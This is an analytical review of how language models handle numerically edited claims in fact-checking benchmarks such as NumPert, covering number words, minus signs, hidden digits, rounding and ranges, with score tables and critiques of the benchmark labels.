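The two studies measure both terms on the left, but neither reports $A_{\text{digits, 10\%}}$, the accuracy on claims whose figure is 10% too high but still in digits, such as "$330,000" in Cuomo's tweet. Without it, DeepSeek's 32-point gap could come almost entirely from size, almost entirely from notation, or from any mixture of the two.

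Adding that one condition would be enough to divide the gap between notation and size. A fuller matched test would present each true claim in six versions, with the original value, the value raised by 10% and the value doubled, each in digits and in words. Comparing digits with words at the same value would isolate the effect of notation, and comparing the 10% increase with doubling in the same notation would isolate the effect of size. The test would also show whether the two interact, for instance if words make errors more likely only when the changed value is close to the original. The versions with the original value would show whether a model answers "false" to everything. The test would cover only increases, whereas random replacements can also lower the value.

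Repeating the test with the numbers in the evidence also written as words would show whether models have difficulty with number words themselves or with the mismatch between a claim in words and evidence in digits.

Research on simpler tasks suggests that notation and the size of the difference between numbers both affect models' accuracy. In *LLMs Know More about Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models which of two numbers is larger. The models were always right when both numbers were in the same notation. When one was in scientific notation, as in 5.7 × 10² against 580, Qwen3-8B was right 70.00% of the time and GPT-4.1 94.19% (both no later than February 2026). Guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1 made errors at every ratio between the two numbers, but made the most when they were close. The errors at every ratio are good evidence that mixed notation can cause errors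 by itself, though scientific notation is not the same as number words.

Models can also make errors when numbers are close together and the notation stays the same. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) reports a test in which a model compared three-digit numerals after seeing 8,192 examples. The model was right 97% of the time when one number was half the other, but only 68% of the time when they differed by a fifteenth. People show a similar effect when comparing digits.

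Numbers written as words are not always harder for models than digits. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) examines embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a program can compare it with other texts. Most of them did slightly better with "twenty-four" than with "24", although their accuracy was low with both. Embedding models do not judge whether claims are true, so this result may not apply to models that do.

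### Accuracy by size of change

Aarnes and Setty also sorted the edited claims in their 2026 test set by how far the new number was from the old one. They left out claims with hidden digits, which have no new value, and could measure the distance for 3,794 of the other 4,579. For ranges, they counted the distance as zero if the original number lay inside the range, and otherwise measured to the nearer end. The untuned Qwen3-8B (no later than October 2026) scored as follows on the answers that the script could read:

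| Distance from the original number | Edited claims | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,373 | 90.17% |
| Up to 10% | 399 | 87.99% |
| Over 10%, up to 25% | 345 | 90.11% |
| Over 25%, up to 50% | 661 | 94.14% |
| Over 50%, up to 100% | 513 | 94.06% |
| Over 100% | 503 | 96.69% |

The error rate was 12% for changes of up to 10% and 3% for changes of more than 100%. This suggests that smaller changes are harder to detect. In the same analysis, fine-tuning on edited claims helped most when the changes were small.

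But these figures understate how often the model misses a newly wrong number, because most of the edited claims (3,221 of 4,579, or about 70%) were already false, as in the Spanish test. Only 813, or 18%, had gone from true to false. On false claims with number-word edits, Qwen3-8B was right 94.65% of the time. If 70% of the claims in the group with changes of up to 10% were also already false, and the model was equally accurate on them, its accuracy on the rest would be about 72%, close to the 69.59% it scored on changed number words alone.

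The small-change groups probably also include some rounded claims that are still true, since rounding 1,025 to "about 1,000" changes the value by 2.4%.

The table doesn't separate size from notation either, because Aarnes and Setty pooled all the types of edit. If they followed the 2025 recipes, number words should have changed by about 10%, and most changes of more than 100% should be random replacements in digits. The counts leave some doubt about whether they did. The test set has 717 changed number-word claims, counting those that were already false, but the group for changes of up to 10% has only 399 claims of any type. At least 318 of the 717 must therefore be in other groups or among the claims whose distance Aarnes and Setty could not measure. Tiny calculation errors may have pushed some exact 10% changes just over the limit. Other claims may have had larger changes, as in the "six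 percent" example. Breaking the table down by type of edit would separate size from notation and show whether the number-word changes followed the recipe.

### When a 10% difference makes a claim false

The label-changing version of the number-word edit assumes that a true claim becomes false when its number rises by 10%. This holds for the unemployment claim, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the rate to one decimal place and 3.85% is not 3.5%. But a true claim that sets an upper limit stays true when the limit rises. If fewer than 50 people attended a meeting, then fewer than 55 did. NumPert's hand check should have caught such cases, but the 2026 paper does not mention a hand check.

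Cuomo's claim is harder to judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash (June 2025), reasoning in writing, mentioned a small discrepancy in the funding figures, which had been raised, but concluded that the claim was "essentially true, even with minor discrepancies". Aarnes and Setty count this as an error. When the prompt included examples of mismatched numbers, the same model pointed to the difference between $13,200 and $12,000 and answered "false".

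There is a good case for the strict verdict, since both KFF Health News and Hall and Roesch give $12,000 for New York, and a fact-checker who saw $13,200 would correct it. "About $13,200" also suggests more precision than "about $12,000", because it is stated to the nearest hundred. How much rounding a claim allows is a separate question.

The case for leniency is that the edit leaves Cuomo's main point intact. He was complaining about a disparity, and $300,000 is 25 times $12,000. The script raised both figures by 10%, so the ratio is still 25. PolitiFact also rated the original Mostly True despite a more substantial omission about who received the money.

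The evidence does not clearly contradict the higher figure for Montana and Nebraska, either. Hall and Roesch write that providers there had received "over $300,000" per case, which is consistent with $340,000. The totals and case counts in their article work out at about $282,000 per case for Montana and $284,000 for Nebraska, which is too low even for the original claim. But their source list includes a *New York Times* headline that gives a figure of $379,000 for Nebraska, which is high enough for the edited claim.

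Reported cases were rising so fast that the same arithmetic gives New York about $9,700 per case on the day of the tweet. That is about $2,300 below the original $12,000, whereas the edit to $13,200 changed the figure by $1,200. A rule that made every 10% difference decisive would have to specify which day's case count to use.

Some of the errors on changed number words are therefore disagreements about how exact a claim must be rather than failures to compare two numbers. This explanation is weaker for random replacements, which are seldom close enough to pass as minor discrepancies. GPT-5 (August 2025) still missed 23 of 213 random replacements, compared with 29 of 213 changed number words. Aarnes and Setty looked for patterns in the written reasoning of only two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-32B, and do not say in how many of the errors the model mentioned the difference and then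 dismissed it.

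## Negative signs and hidden digits

Another edit puts a minus sign in front of a percentage in a claim, so "4%" becomes "-4%". A further edit hides a number by replacing each character with a # sign. Aarnes and Setty (2026) replace commas too, so "100,000" becomes "#######". In one of their examples they also replace the percent sign, so "3.5%" becomes "####".

Both studies add minus signs only to percentages. Aarnes and Setty explain that writers usually express a negative amount of money or time with a word such as "decrease". The same is often true of percentages, since "fell by 4%" is more natural than "-4%" in most sentences. Because of this restriction, each study has only about 50 true claims with an added minus sign. Both studies label a true claim False after adding a minus sign or hiding digits.

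### Scores on the two edits

Every model did worse on these edits than on any other kind. The table shows zero-shot accuracy on claims that were true before the edit, where "false" counts as the right answer.

| Study | Model and version date | Minus sign | Hidden digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumPert | GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | 25.49% | 11.27% |
| | GPT-4o, August 2024 | 47.06% | 19.25% |
| | o3, April 2025 | 25.49% | 21.60% |
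| | Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning, June 2025 | 54.90% | 25.82% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, June 2025 | 58.82% | 16.90% |
| | GPT-5, August 2025 | 33.33% | 19.72% |
| | Llama 3.3-70B, no later than November 2025 | 62.75% | 10.80% |
| | DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, no later than November 2025 | 39.22% | 23.47% |
| | DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning, no later than November 2025 | 31.91% | 10.63% |
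| | Qwen3-32B without reasoning, no later than November 2025 | 43.14% | 16.43% |
| | Qwen3-32B with reasoning, no later than November 2025 | 34.04% | 12.38% |
| 2026 study | GPT-5.4 Pro, no later than October 2026 | 39.22% | 17.00% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash, training knowledge to January 2025 | 53.85% | 19.62% |
| | Qwen3-32B, no later than November 2025 | 36.00% | 16.19% |
| | Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning, no later than October 2026 | 27.27% | 8.87% |

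In NumPert's main zero-shot results, no model got more than 26% of the hidden-digit claims right, and GPT-5.4 Pro did no better a year later under the same kind of prompt. Some models did better when the prompt included examples of edited claims. GPT-5 answered "false" to 190 of 213 claims when a number was replaced with a random one, but to only 42 of 213 when digits were hidden.

The models score low because they treat the edited claims much like the originals. GPT-5.4 Pro called 78.12% of the original true claims true and 83.00% of the versions with hidden digits. In eight of NumPert's eleven sets of results, the model tested accepted hidden-digit claims more often than the originals. If Aarnes and Setty had labelled these claims True, GPT-5.4 Pro would have scored 83% instead of 17%, so its score depends almost entirely on whether False is the right label.

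The minus-sign scores vary more between models, but they are also less certain. GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 39.22% represents 20 right answers out of 51, with a 95% interval of roughly 27% to 53%. GPT-5 got 17 right, only three fewer. Chance would not easily explain the difference between the highest score, from Llama (interval about 49% to 75%), and the lowest, from GPT-4o-mini (about 16% to 39%). Llama was nearly the worst on hidden digits, so the two edits probably don't measure a single skill.

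The Spanish test includes minus signs but not hidden digits. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B (no later than October 2026) scored 35.29% on the minus-sign claims, which Aarnes and Setty describe as below chance. There were 70 of these claims, but the model gave unreadable answers to about three-quarters of all the Spanish claims whose label had changed. If the same share of its minus-sign answers were unreadable, the score is based on about 17 answers, 6 of them right. The confidence interval would then be about 17% to 59%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

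### What the models wrote about the odd numbers

The models' written reasoning in NumPert suggests why they accept these claims. In one edited claim, state offices bought "more than $#########" worth of vehicles in two years. The response from Gemini 2.5 Flash (June 2025) identified the placeholder, cited a figure of more than $11 million from the evidence, and gave the answer "true". Aarnes and Setty describe this as completing the claim instead of verifying it.

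Models often treated a minus sign as a typing error or a misplaced hyphen and judged the claim without it. In their 2026 paper, Aarnes and Setty suggest that a model which matches wording will confirm a claim with a minus sign because the claim still looks so much like the evidence. This may explain some of the errors, but a model that labels the sign a typo has detected the difference and disregarded it.

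We don't know how common either kind of reasoning was, because Aarnes and Setty gave no counts and concentrated on errors that disappeared when the prompt included examples of edited claims. Written-out reasoning lowered accuracy on hidden digits for all three models tested both with and without it, by 13 points for DeepSeek, 9 for Gemini and 4 for Qwen. This is some indirect evidence that reasoning gives a model more opportunity to find the missing figure, though unreadable answers may account for part of Gemini's drop.

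Filling in the number doesn't easily explain the results on claims that were false from the start. If a claim is false only because of its number, a model that replaces the hidden number with the one from the evidence should judge the claim true. Yet NumPert's models answered "false" to 89% to 98% of the false claims with hidden digits. GPT-5.4 Pro did so for 96.69%, slightly more than its 95.33% on the unedited false claims. Many of these claims may have been false for reasons other than the number, like the claim about the Republican tax plan. The models may also have picked up the fact-checker's opinion from the rest of the article. Neither study separates these possibilities.

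### Would a human reader do the same?

Neither study reports how people judge these claims. But many readers would probably take a row of # signs for a number that someone had removed or that had failed to display, as in a spreadsheet when a column is too narrow. If they had an article that gave the figure, they could easily fill it in. Before publishing a verdict, a careful fact-checker would still want to know what number the speaker had used.

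How to read a minus sign depends on the quantity. An unemployment rate can't be negative, so it is reasonable to suspect a typo in "unemployment fell to -3.5%". Inflation and economic growth can be negative, so for them the sign reverses the meaning. A claim that the economy grew by -2% when it grew by 2% is seriously wrong, and a fact-checking program that ignores the sign could label it true.

Some sentences are ambiguous even when a negative value is possible. "Sales fell by -4%" literally describes a rise, but many people would read it as a 4% fall and treat the minus sign as redundant. On that reading, the False label is doubtful if the evidence reports a 4% fall. NumPert's hand check may have removed such claims, but Aarnes and Setty do not report scores separately for impossible, meaningful and redundant minus signs.

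Writing "minus 4 percent" in words would test the typo explanation, because nobody could mistake the word "minus" for a stray hyphen. A model that still answered "true" would be making a more serious error, at least for quantities that can be negative.

### Is a claim with a missing number false?

In their 2026 paper, Aarnes and Setty label hidden-digit claims False because, they say, the edit makes a claim false "through the omission of its numerical values". They note that this differs from their other edits, which change or restate a value.

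The objection is that leaving something out of a true statement doesn't normally make it false. If a company earned $5 million, it is also true that the company earned money. A claim that it earned "$#########" is incomplete but doesn't contradict the evidence. The rest of the sentence may also be checkable. With its figure hidden, the unemployment claim still includes the detail that the rate matched the lowest in five decades.

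Aarnes and Setty described the edit in 2025 as "requiring inference from evidence", and the models did infer the missing number.

In both studies, the instructions were to answer "true" if the claim was true and "false" if it was false. There was no "cannot tell" option, and the instructions did not extend "false" to claims that could not be checked. The best defence of labelling claims with missing numbers "false" is that a fact-checker should approve only what the evidence confirms, and no evidence can confirm a figure that the claim doesn't state. "False" may also be the safer verdict, because a reader who sees "true" beside such a claim might assume that the program had checked the number.

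Even an answer that counts as right can show the problem. When the prompt included an example with a hidden number, Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its verdict on the vehicle claim to "false". But it explained that the claim was "inherently un-verifiable", which supports a third verdict rather than "false".

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats missing information differently. One of its tests uses school maths questions that lack one necessary value, and the right response is to decline, express doubt or ask for clarification.

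AtomEval also shows why removing information from a claim makes a changed or unchanged verdict hard to interpret. Cen had language models rewrite false claims by dropping or weakening details. The most extreme set of rewrites changed a fact-checking model's verdict 78.40% of the time, but only 0.27% of the time if the rewrite also had to preserve the original false statement. Most of the apparent errors were therefore verdicts on a different claim. Hiding digits in a true claim makes an unchanged verdict similarly hard to interpret, because the weakened claim usually remains true.

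A "cannot tell" option might not have changed many of the models' answers. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, gave models questions that lacked information needed to answer them. The models, all available by May 2026, declined to answer only 18.6% to 41.4% of the time. After further training, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters detected that information was missing in 77.8% of cases but declined to answer in only 63.6%. Similarly, Gemini's answer about the vehicles mentioned the placeholder but still gave a verdict. Larger models may not do better, since *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that the ability to decline unanswerable questions did not improve with model size.

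The comparison is limited, however, because Gu and colleagues used questions that could not be answered from the information supplied, so a model had to invent something, whereas the evidence in the hidden-digit test often contains the missing figure. A model that fills it in is making a reasonable guess about what the speaker said. It hasn't necessarily failed to compare two quantities, because the claim supplies only one.

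### How much the headline figures depend on these edits

Aarnes and Setty do not say which result lies behind the drop of "up to 62%" in NumPert's abstract, but two in their tables match it, both from prompts with two worked examples:

- Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning (June 2025) fell by 62.10 points on hidden digits, from 85.00% to 22.90%.
- GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) fell by 62.16 points on minus signs, from 89.62% to 27.45%.

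The largest drop for a commercial model was 74.12 points, for GPT-4o-mini on hidden digits without worked examples. Without the negative-sign and hidden-digit edits, the largest would be 38.91 points, for GPT-4o-mini on changed number words with two worked examples.

Hidden digits also have a large effect on the 2026 headline. Aarnes and Setty report an average of 73.96% for GPT-5.4 Pro on label-changing edits. Without hidden digits, and with each remaining edit weighted by its number of claims in the test set, the average is

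$$\frac{139(92.70)+216(86.06)+190(93.44)+52(39.22)+216(90.14)}{139+216+190+52+216}\approx 87.0\%.$$

The terms are, in order, rounding with "about", number words, ranges, minus signs and random replacements. The same calculation for all the models that Aarnes and Setty prompted without worked examples in 2026 gives:

| Model and version date | All six edits | Without hidden digits | Without hidden digits or minus signs |
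|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, no later than October 2026 | 72.3% | 87.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, training knowledge to January 2025 | 73.7% | 88.1% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, no later than November 2025 | 67.9% | 81.6% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning, no later than October 2026 | 62.8% | 77.1% | 80.5% |

The first column matches the published averages for the two Qwen3 models but is 1.7 points below the published average for GPT-5.4 Pro. That published average seems to also include the model's score on the unedited claims.

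Removing claims with hidden digits raises every average by about 14 or 15 points, so it barely changes how the four models compare. It matters much more for the comparison in the paper's abstract between GPT-5.4 Pro (74.0%) and a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B (98.7%). The Qwen model was trained on hidden-digit claims labelled False, whereas GPT-5.4 Pro had no information about that convention. Without the hidden-digit claims, the gap falls from about 25 points to between 11 and 12.

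## Rounding, "about" and ranges

A claim can give a different number from the evidence and still be true. If 1,025 people attended a meeting, then "about 1,000 people attended" is accurate, and so is "between 900 and 1,100 attended". "About" is an approximator, a word that loosens the stated quantity and so changes what would make the claim true. A veracity classifier therefore has to detect that two numbers differ and judge whether the claim's wording allows for the difference.

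### A simple tolerance rule

By a common convention, a rounded figure may be wrong by at most half of its rounding unit. If $x$ is the true value, $r$ is the stated value and $u$ is the unit, the claim is true when

$$|x-r|\le \frac{u}{2}.$$

If a speaker rounds to the nearest hundred, the largest allowed error is 50. When the actual number is 1,025, "about 1,000" is true because it is off by 25, and "about 1,200" is false because it is off by 175.

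Speakers seldom say what unit they are rounding to. The number 1,000 could be rounded to the nearest 10, 100, 500 or 1,000. If the true figure is 1,025, then 1,000 is close enough for all of these units except 10. "About 1,200" is false for any usual unit.

The rule explains why rounding works in only one direction. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that people can usually report 52 as 50, but that reporting 50 as 52 can mislead. A figure of 50, read as rounded to the nearest ten, can be off by up to 5, while 52 looks exact to the nearest one and can be off by only 0.5. Some earlier fact-checking work used a fixed percentage limit, which ignores this difference. A 5% limit, for example, would accept both 50 for 52 and 52 for 50.

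The edited version of Andrew Cuomo's tweet is also false under this rule, which allows "about $13,200" to be off by at most $50. The evidence gives $12,000.

However, a claim can pass the test and still be a poor description. An unemployment rate of 24% becomes "about 20%" when rounded to the nearest ten. The error is within the 5-point limit, but few economists would accept that description.

### What linguists say about round numbers

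In 1999 the linguist Peter Lasersohn introduced the idea of a pragmatic halo, the set of nearby values that count as close enough to the stated one for the purpose at hand. In 2007 Manfred Krifka added that people tend to read round numbers loosely and other numbers exactly. "It cost $50" suggests a price of around $50, while "it cost $48" suggests exactly $48.

Aly and Vlachos (2024) apply the halo to fact-checking in *TabVer*. If the footballer Lionel Messi scored 101 goals, a social media post saying he scored 100 might pass as true, but the same sentence in a scientific article would be wrong.

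Adding "about" to a round number makes it compatible with a slightly different exact figure. A speaker can say "Messi scored about 100 goals; he scored 102" without contradiction. Without "about", the second half corrects the first. This affects labels because the annotators of FEVEROUS, a fact-checking collection based on Wikipedia, had instructions to reject a number that didn't match exactly unless a word such as "about" came with it.

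Unlike "about", a range has definite ends. According to *Explaining vague language* (2024), "around 40 people attended" has no sharp limits, whereas "between 30 and 50 people attended" is false at 29 and at 51. Listeners can also infer from "around 40" that numbers near 40 are the most likely, while the range only rules out numbers outside it. It should therefore be easier to establish whether a claim that gives a range is true.

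How a listener should interpret "around" also depends on what the number measures. *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (2020) contrasts "around 18 kilometres", which may round off a distance known to the metre, with "around 18" used for a count of whole things. With the count there is nothing to round off, so the listener should conclude that the speaker isn't sure.

### Tests of how language models read round numbers

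In *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro (all versions from February 2025 or earlier) what a buyer had said about the price of a kettle, watch or laptop. The models then estimated the probability of various actual prices. People had a small preference for exact readings of sharp numbers such as $51. The models showed the opposite pattern, with a large preference for exact readings of round numbers such as $50.

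The models' estimates of what such items usually cost correlated closely with people's, so poor price estimates don't explain the result. When the prompt included a worked example of reasoning about the speaker's intentions, two of the three models' judgements moved clearly closer to people's.

Newer models can also be very literal. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated one of the laptop questions, in which the buyer says "It cost $51". People gave only about a 19% probability that the price was actually $51, presumably because so few laptops are that cheap. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100% in every run, and GPT-5.2 gave about 80% (both no later than April 2026). Wu and colleagues chose this case because the models differed so much from people, which means it is not typical. It also concerns an implausible price more than rounding.

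Neither experiment used the word "about", but *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (Mühlenbernd, 2026) compared "The bicycle cost $500" with "The bicycle cost about $500", spoken either to an insurance agent or to a friend. In an earlier experiment, 371 people had rated the precise speaker as more competent, and the gap was wider in situations that called for precision, such as the insurance claim. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (all no later than April 2026) reproduced the direction of every such effect, but Gemini greatly exaggerated many of them, some to more than two or three times their size in people. The models were rating speakers rather than judging whether claims were true, but the results show that they respond to "about" and that Gemini can penalise it too heavily.

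Aly and Vlachos took claims that a classifier had correctly judged to be supported by a table, changed the numbers or the words around them, and measured how often the verdict stayed "supported". Their baseline was MistralOrca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from no later than November 2024, fine-tuned on 64 claims. It kept its verdict 63.4% of the time when they added 1 to a number, which should make a claim false under the FEVEROUS rule, but only 40.6% of the time when they added a word such as "about". Their own system, which compares the quantities in an explicit step, did better in both cases, keeping its verdict 36.3% and 57.0% of the time.

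### NumPert's recipes

In NumPert, Aarnes and Setty round each number according to its type and put "about" in front:

- Counts go to the nearest ten, hundred, thousand or hundred thousand, depending on their size.
- Percentages go to the nearest ten or hundred, but small ones keep their exact value.
- Sums of money follow the rule for counts, and small sums keep their decimals.
- Dates go to the nearest decade.
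- Times go to the nearest ten or hundred.
- Decimals below 10 go to the nearest half.

To make the label-changing version, the script multiplies the number by 0.5, 0.6, 1.4 or 1.5, chosen at random, and then rounds the result. If it rounded to the nearest hundred, 1,025 would become "about 500", "about 600", "about 1,400" or "about 1,500". The paper's example, "about 1200 dollars", doesn't follow this procedure, because it is only 17% too high.

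Ranges run from 10% below the number to 10% above it. For ordinals, the range extends one step either side, so "third" becomes a range from second to fourth. In the label-changing version, the range excludes the original number. The published example is again looser than the rule, turning "25 percent" into "between 20 and 30 percent" rather than 22.5 to 27.5.

Most wrong roundings are therefore off by 40% to 50%, while NumPert's changed number words are off by 10%. A model may do better on wrong roundings than on changed number words only because the larger errors are easier to detect.

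### Results in both directions

The table gives zero-shot results for claims that were true before the edit. The first three score columns show how often the model correctly answered "true", and the last two how often it correctly answered "false".

| Model and version date | Original | Correct "about" | Correct range | Wrong "about" | Wrong range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NumPert** | | | | | |
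| GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | 85.38% | 81.18% | 79.79% | 68.24% | 75.00% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 80.00% | 68.82% | 55.32% | 88.82% | 91.49% |
| o3, April 2025 | 75.77% | 74.71% | 77.66% | 89.41% | 90.96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning, June 2025 | 82.69% | 60.69% | 43.92% | 95.29% | 93.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, June 2025 | 71.54% | 68.24% | 61.70% | 88.82% | 90.43% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 76.15% | 75.29% | 73.40% | 93.53% | 92.02% |
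| Llama 3.3-70B, no later than November 2025 | 87.32% | 71.76% | 70.21% | 87.65% | 82.45% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, no later than November 2025 | 81.69% | 75.29% | 67.55% | 89.41% | 81.91% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning, no later than November 2025 | 87.44% | 81.44% | 79.23% | 85.06% | 86.98% |
| Qwen3-32B without reasoning, no later than November 2025 | 84.35% | 73.53% | 62.23% | 78.24% | 80.32% |
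| Qwen3-32B with reasoning, no later than November 2025 | 85.99% | 79.39% | 78.24% | 89.38% | 87.64% |
| **2026 study** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, no later than October 2026 | 78.12% | 77.04% | 82.39% | 92.70% | 93.44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, training knowledge to January 2025 | 74.71% | 70.80% | 74.33% | 91.97% | 92.43% |
| Qwen3-32B, no later than November 2025 | 85.55% | 77.44% | 81.01% | 88.64% | 86.67% |
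| Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning, no later than October 2026 | 86.35% | 80.51% | 85.29% | 85.05% | 82.35% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning had the largest falls. It accepted 82.69% of the original true claims, but only 60.69% of the correct roundings and 43.92% of the correct ranges. It also rejected over 93% of both the wrong roundings and the wrong ranges.

Gemini seems to be strict about exact figures. It accepted 43.92% of the correct ranges and 6.91% of the wrong ones, whereas a model that ignored numbers would accept both equally often. It also accepted 79.81% of true claims with the same value written in words, so it wasn't rejecting every rewritten number.

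Simple digit matching could explain part of the result for "about". Many figures in political claims are already round, so "$12,000" becomes "about $12,000" and still matches the evidence exactly. A model that searched the evidence for the same digits would accept those claims and reject both figures that were actually rounded and figures that were wrong. Digit matching explains the result for ranges less well, because the ends of a range will seldom appear in the evidence. Gemini accepted correct ranges six times as often as wrong ones, so it must have compared the quantities in at least some claims.

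Strictness still made Gemini worse at judging ranges. The combined score is one a model can't raise by favouring one answer. On ranges, Gemini scored 37.0, the lowest in the table, compared with 65.4 for GPT-5.

GPT-4o-mini made the opposite mistake. It accepted about 80% of the correct roundings and ranges, but also 32% of the wrong roundings and 25% of the wrong ranges. Most of those wrong roundings were off by 40% or more, so this looks more like inattention to numbers.

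GPT-5 accepted correct roundings and ranges almost as often as the original claims. Its acceptance rate fell by 0.86 points for roundings and 2.75 points for ranges. GPT-5.4 Pro's rate fell by 1.08 points for correct roundings and rose by 4.27 points for correct ranges, but with 139 roundings and 190 ranges, both changes could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 Pro accepted only about 10 wrong roundings and 12 wrong ranges. Both models seem to handle approximation well. They also rejected about a quarter of the unedited claims, and most of their errors on the correct versions probably have the same causes as those rejections.

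Having models write out their reasoning raised acceptance of correct ranges by 12 points for DeepSeek, 16 for Qwen3-32B and 18 for Gemini, and acceptance of correct roundings by 6 to 8 points. A model that writes out its reasoning can check, for example, that 25 lies between 22.5 and 27.5.

But reasoning can also become repetitive. One edited claim said that blocking the expansion of Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, had left "about 34,000 veterans" without insurance, while the highest figure in the evidence was 23,000. Qwen3-32B stated that 34,000 was above every estimate, then wrote nearly 7,000 tokens containing 198 mentions of 23,000. Aarnes and Setty list the case as an error. The model had identified the difference, so the difficulty was in judging how it affected the claim's truth.

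Gemini's large falls did not recur in 2026, when it accepted 70.80% of correct roundings and 74.33% of correct ranges. The reasoning setting may partly explain this, since these scores are closer to Gemini's NumPert results with reasoning. Unreadable answers may explain most of the rest. Aarnes and Setty exclude them from the 2026 scores, and 16% of Gemini's answers to true claims with label-preserving edits were unreadable. If the share was the same for correct ranges and each unreadable answer counted as an error, Gemini's score on those ranges would be about 62%, almost the same as the 61.70% in NumPert.

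In ten of NumPert's eleven sets of results, models accepted fewer correct ranges than correct roundings, but in the 2026 paper all four models accepted more correct ranges. The wording of the ranges may also have changed. NumPert's examples use "between 20 and 30 percent", while the 2026 paper's example uses the more compact "25–35 million". Nobody has tested whether that difference affects the models' verdicts.

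Loosening a number can also make a false claim true. If a claim is false only because it gives 25% where the evidence gives 27%, widening the figure to "between 22.5 and 27.5 percent" makes it true, but both studies would still label it False. Most of the models tested without fine-tuning in 2026 did slightly worse on false claims with ranges than on the unedited ones. GPT-5.4 Pro fell from 95.33% to 94.65%, and Qwen3-8B from 94.30% to 92.18%. Some of the verdicts counted as extra errors may be correct.

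### "Over", "more than" and "up to"

Two labels in the 2026 paper's "over 30 million filed" example are doubtful. Aarnes and Setty label "over 10–15 million filed" False, though it is literally true if more than 30 million people filed. They treat "over 25–35 million filed" as still true, but if 30.5 million people filed, that is right only if the phrase means more than 25 million rather than more than 35 million. Both labels are right only if the reader ignores "over" and treats each phrase as an ordinary range.

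The best argument for the False label is that the edited claim is misleading. Someone who hears that over 10 million people filed will probably assume the total wasn't three times as high. Linguists call this kind of suggestion an implicature and distinguish it from what the sentence literally says.

*Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs* (2024) explains that a speaker can cancel an implicature, or suggested meaning, but not a literal one, which gives one way to tell them apart. For example, "Over 10 million filed, and in fact over 30 million did" makes sense, but "Over 30 million filed, and in fact only 20 million did" is a contradiction.

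Phrases such as "more than" and "at least" often also suggest that the speaker can't be more precise, as *Can Vision-Language Models Infer Speaker's Ignorance?* (2025) discusses. The suggestion tends to be stronger with "at least", so "a hexagon has at least five sides" sounds odder than "a hexagon has more than four sides", though both are true.

Fact-checkers take misleading suggestions into account, and PolitiFact has intermediate ratings for claims that are accurate but leave something out. Aarnes and Setty's prompt allowed only "true" or "false" and didn't mention misleading claims. A model that answered "true" to "over 10–15 million filed" would be following the instructions, but its answer would count as an error.

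Models may well read such sentences literally. *Neither True nor False* (2026) included sentences in its test that are literally true but have a false implicature. No model rejected any of them when prompted without examples, and the highest rejection rate under any prompt was 15%, for Llama 3.1. The models date from October 2026 or earlier, and at least one had only 7 billion parameters, so stronger models could behave differently.

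Whether an edit makes a claim false depends on the direction of the change and on the words around the number:

| Wording of the true claim | If the edit lowers the number | If the edit raises the number |
|---|---|---|
| "1,025" or "about 1,000" | false if the change is beyond the tolerance | false if the change is beyond the tolerance |
| "over", "more than", "at least" | still literally true | false once the number passes the true value |
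| "up to", "at most", "fewer than" | false once the number passes the true value | still literally true |

Two of NumPert's four multipliers lower the number. If the script chooses among the four equally often, about half of its label-changing edits to claims with "more than" or "up to" should leave the claim literally true. A script could avoid this by choosing whether to raise or lower the number based on the claim's wording. Aly and Vlachos do this in their test, where 12 becomes "at most 10" for a false claim and "at most 15" for a true one.

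The hand check in NumPert should have removed such cases, but it may have missed some. One example in the paper's error analysis is a claim that more than 2 million work opportunities had been created and that young people had taken up more than 1 million of them. The figures in the evidence are 2.5 million and 1.1 million. Aarnes and Setty write that the model should have rejected the claim, though both figures satisfy it. The label is wrong unless they quoted the wording from before the edit.

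Neither study counts the claims that contain such words. GPT-5.4 Pro's scores give a rough limit on how many claims are mislabelled this way, because a model that read every claim literally would get each mislabelled one wrong. It missed only about 22 wrong roundings and ranges out of 320 readable answers, so either few labels are wrong in this way or the model also rejects claims that are true but misleading.

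Accepting a claim when the figure falls just short of its stated limit is also an error. "More than $25 million" is false if the figure is $24.9 million. A fine-tuned model in the 2026 study got this wrong when the evidence changed.

### Years rounded to a decade

The recipes work badly for dates. Rounding to the nearest decade turns 2016 into "about 2020", which passes the half-unit rule because the error is four years and the limit is five. An error that small would be very good for the date of a medieval church. But the claim that Donald Trump won the presidential election in 2016 would become the claim that he won it in about 2020, when he lost. It is reasonable for a model to reject the second version, though the recipe labels it True.

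The label-changing version has the opposite problem. If the script applies the multipliers to years as written, 2016 becomes "about 1010", "about 1210", "about 2820" or "about 3020". A model can reject any of these without using the evidence. Ranges could be just as strange, since 10% either side of 2016 is 1814 to 2218. NumPert doesn't describe a separate range rule for years, and people may have removed the worst examples by hand.

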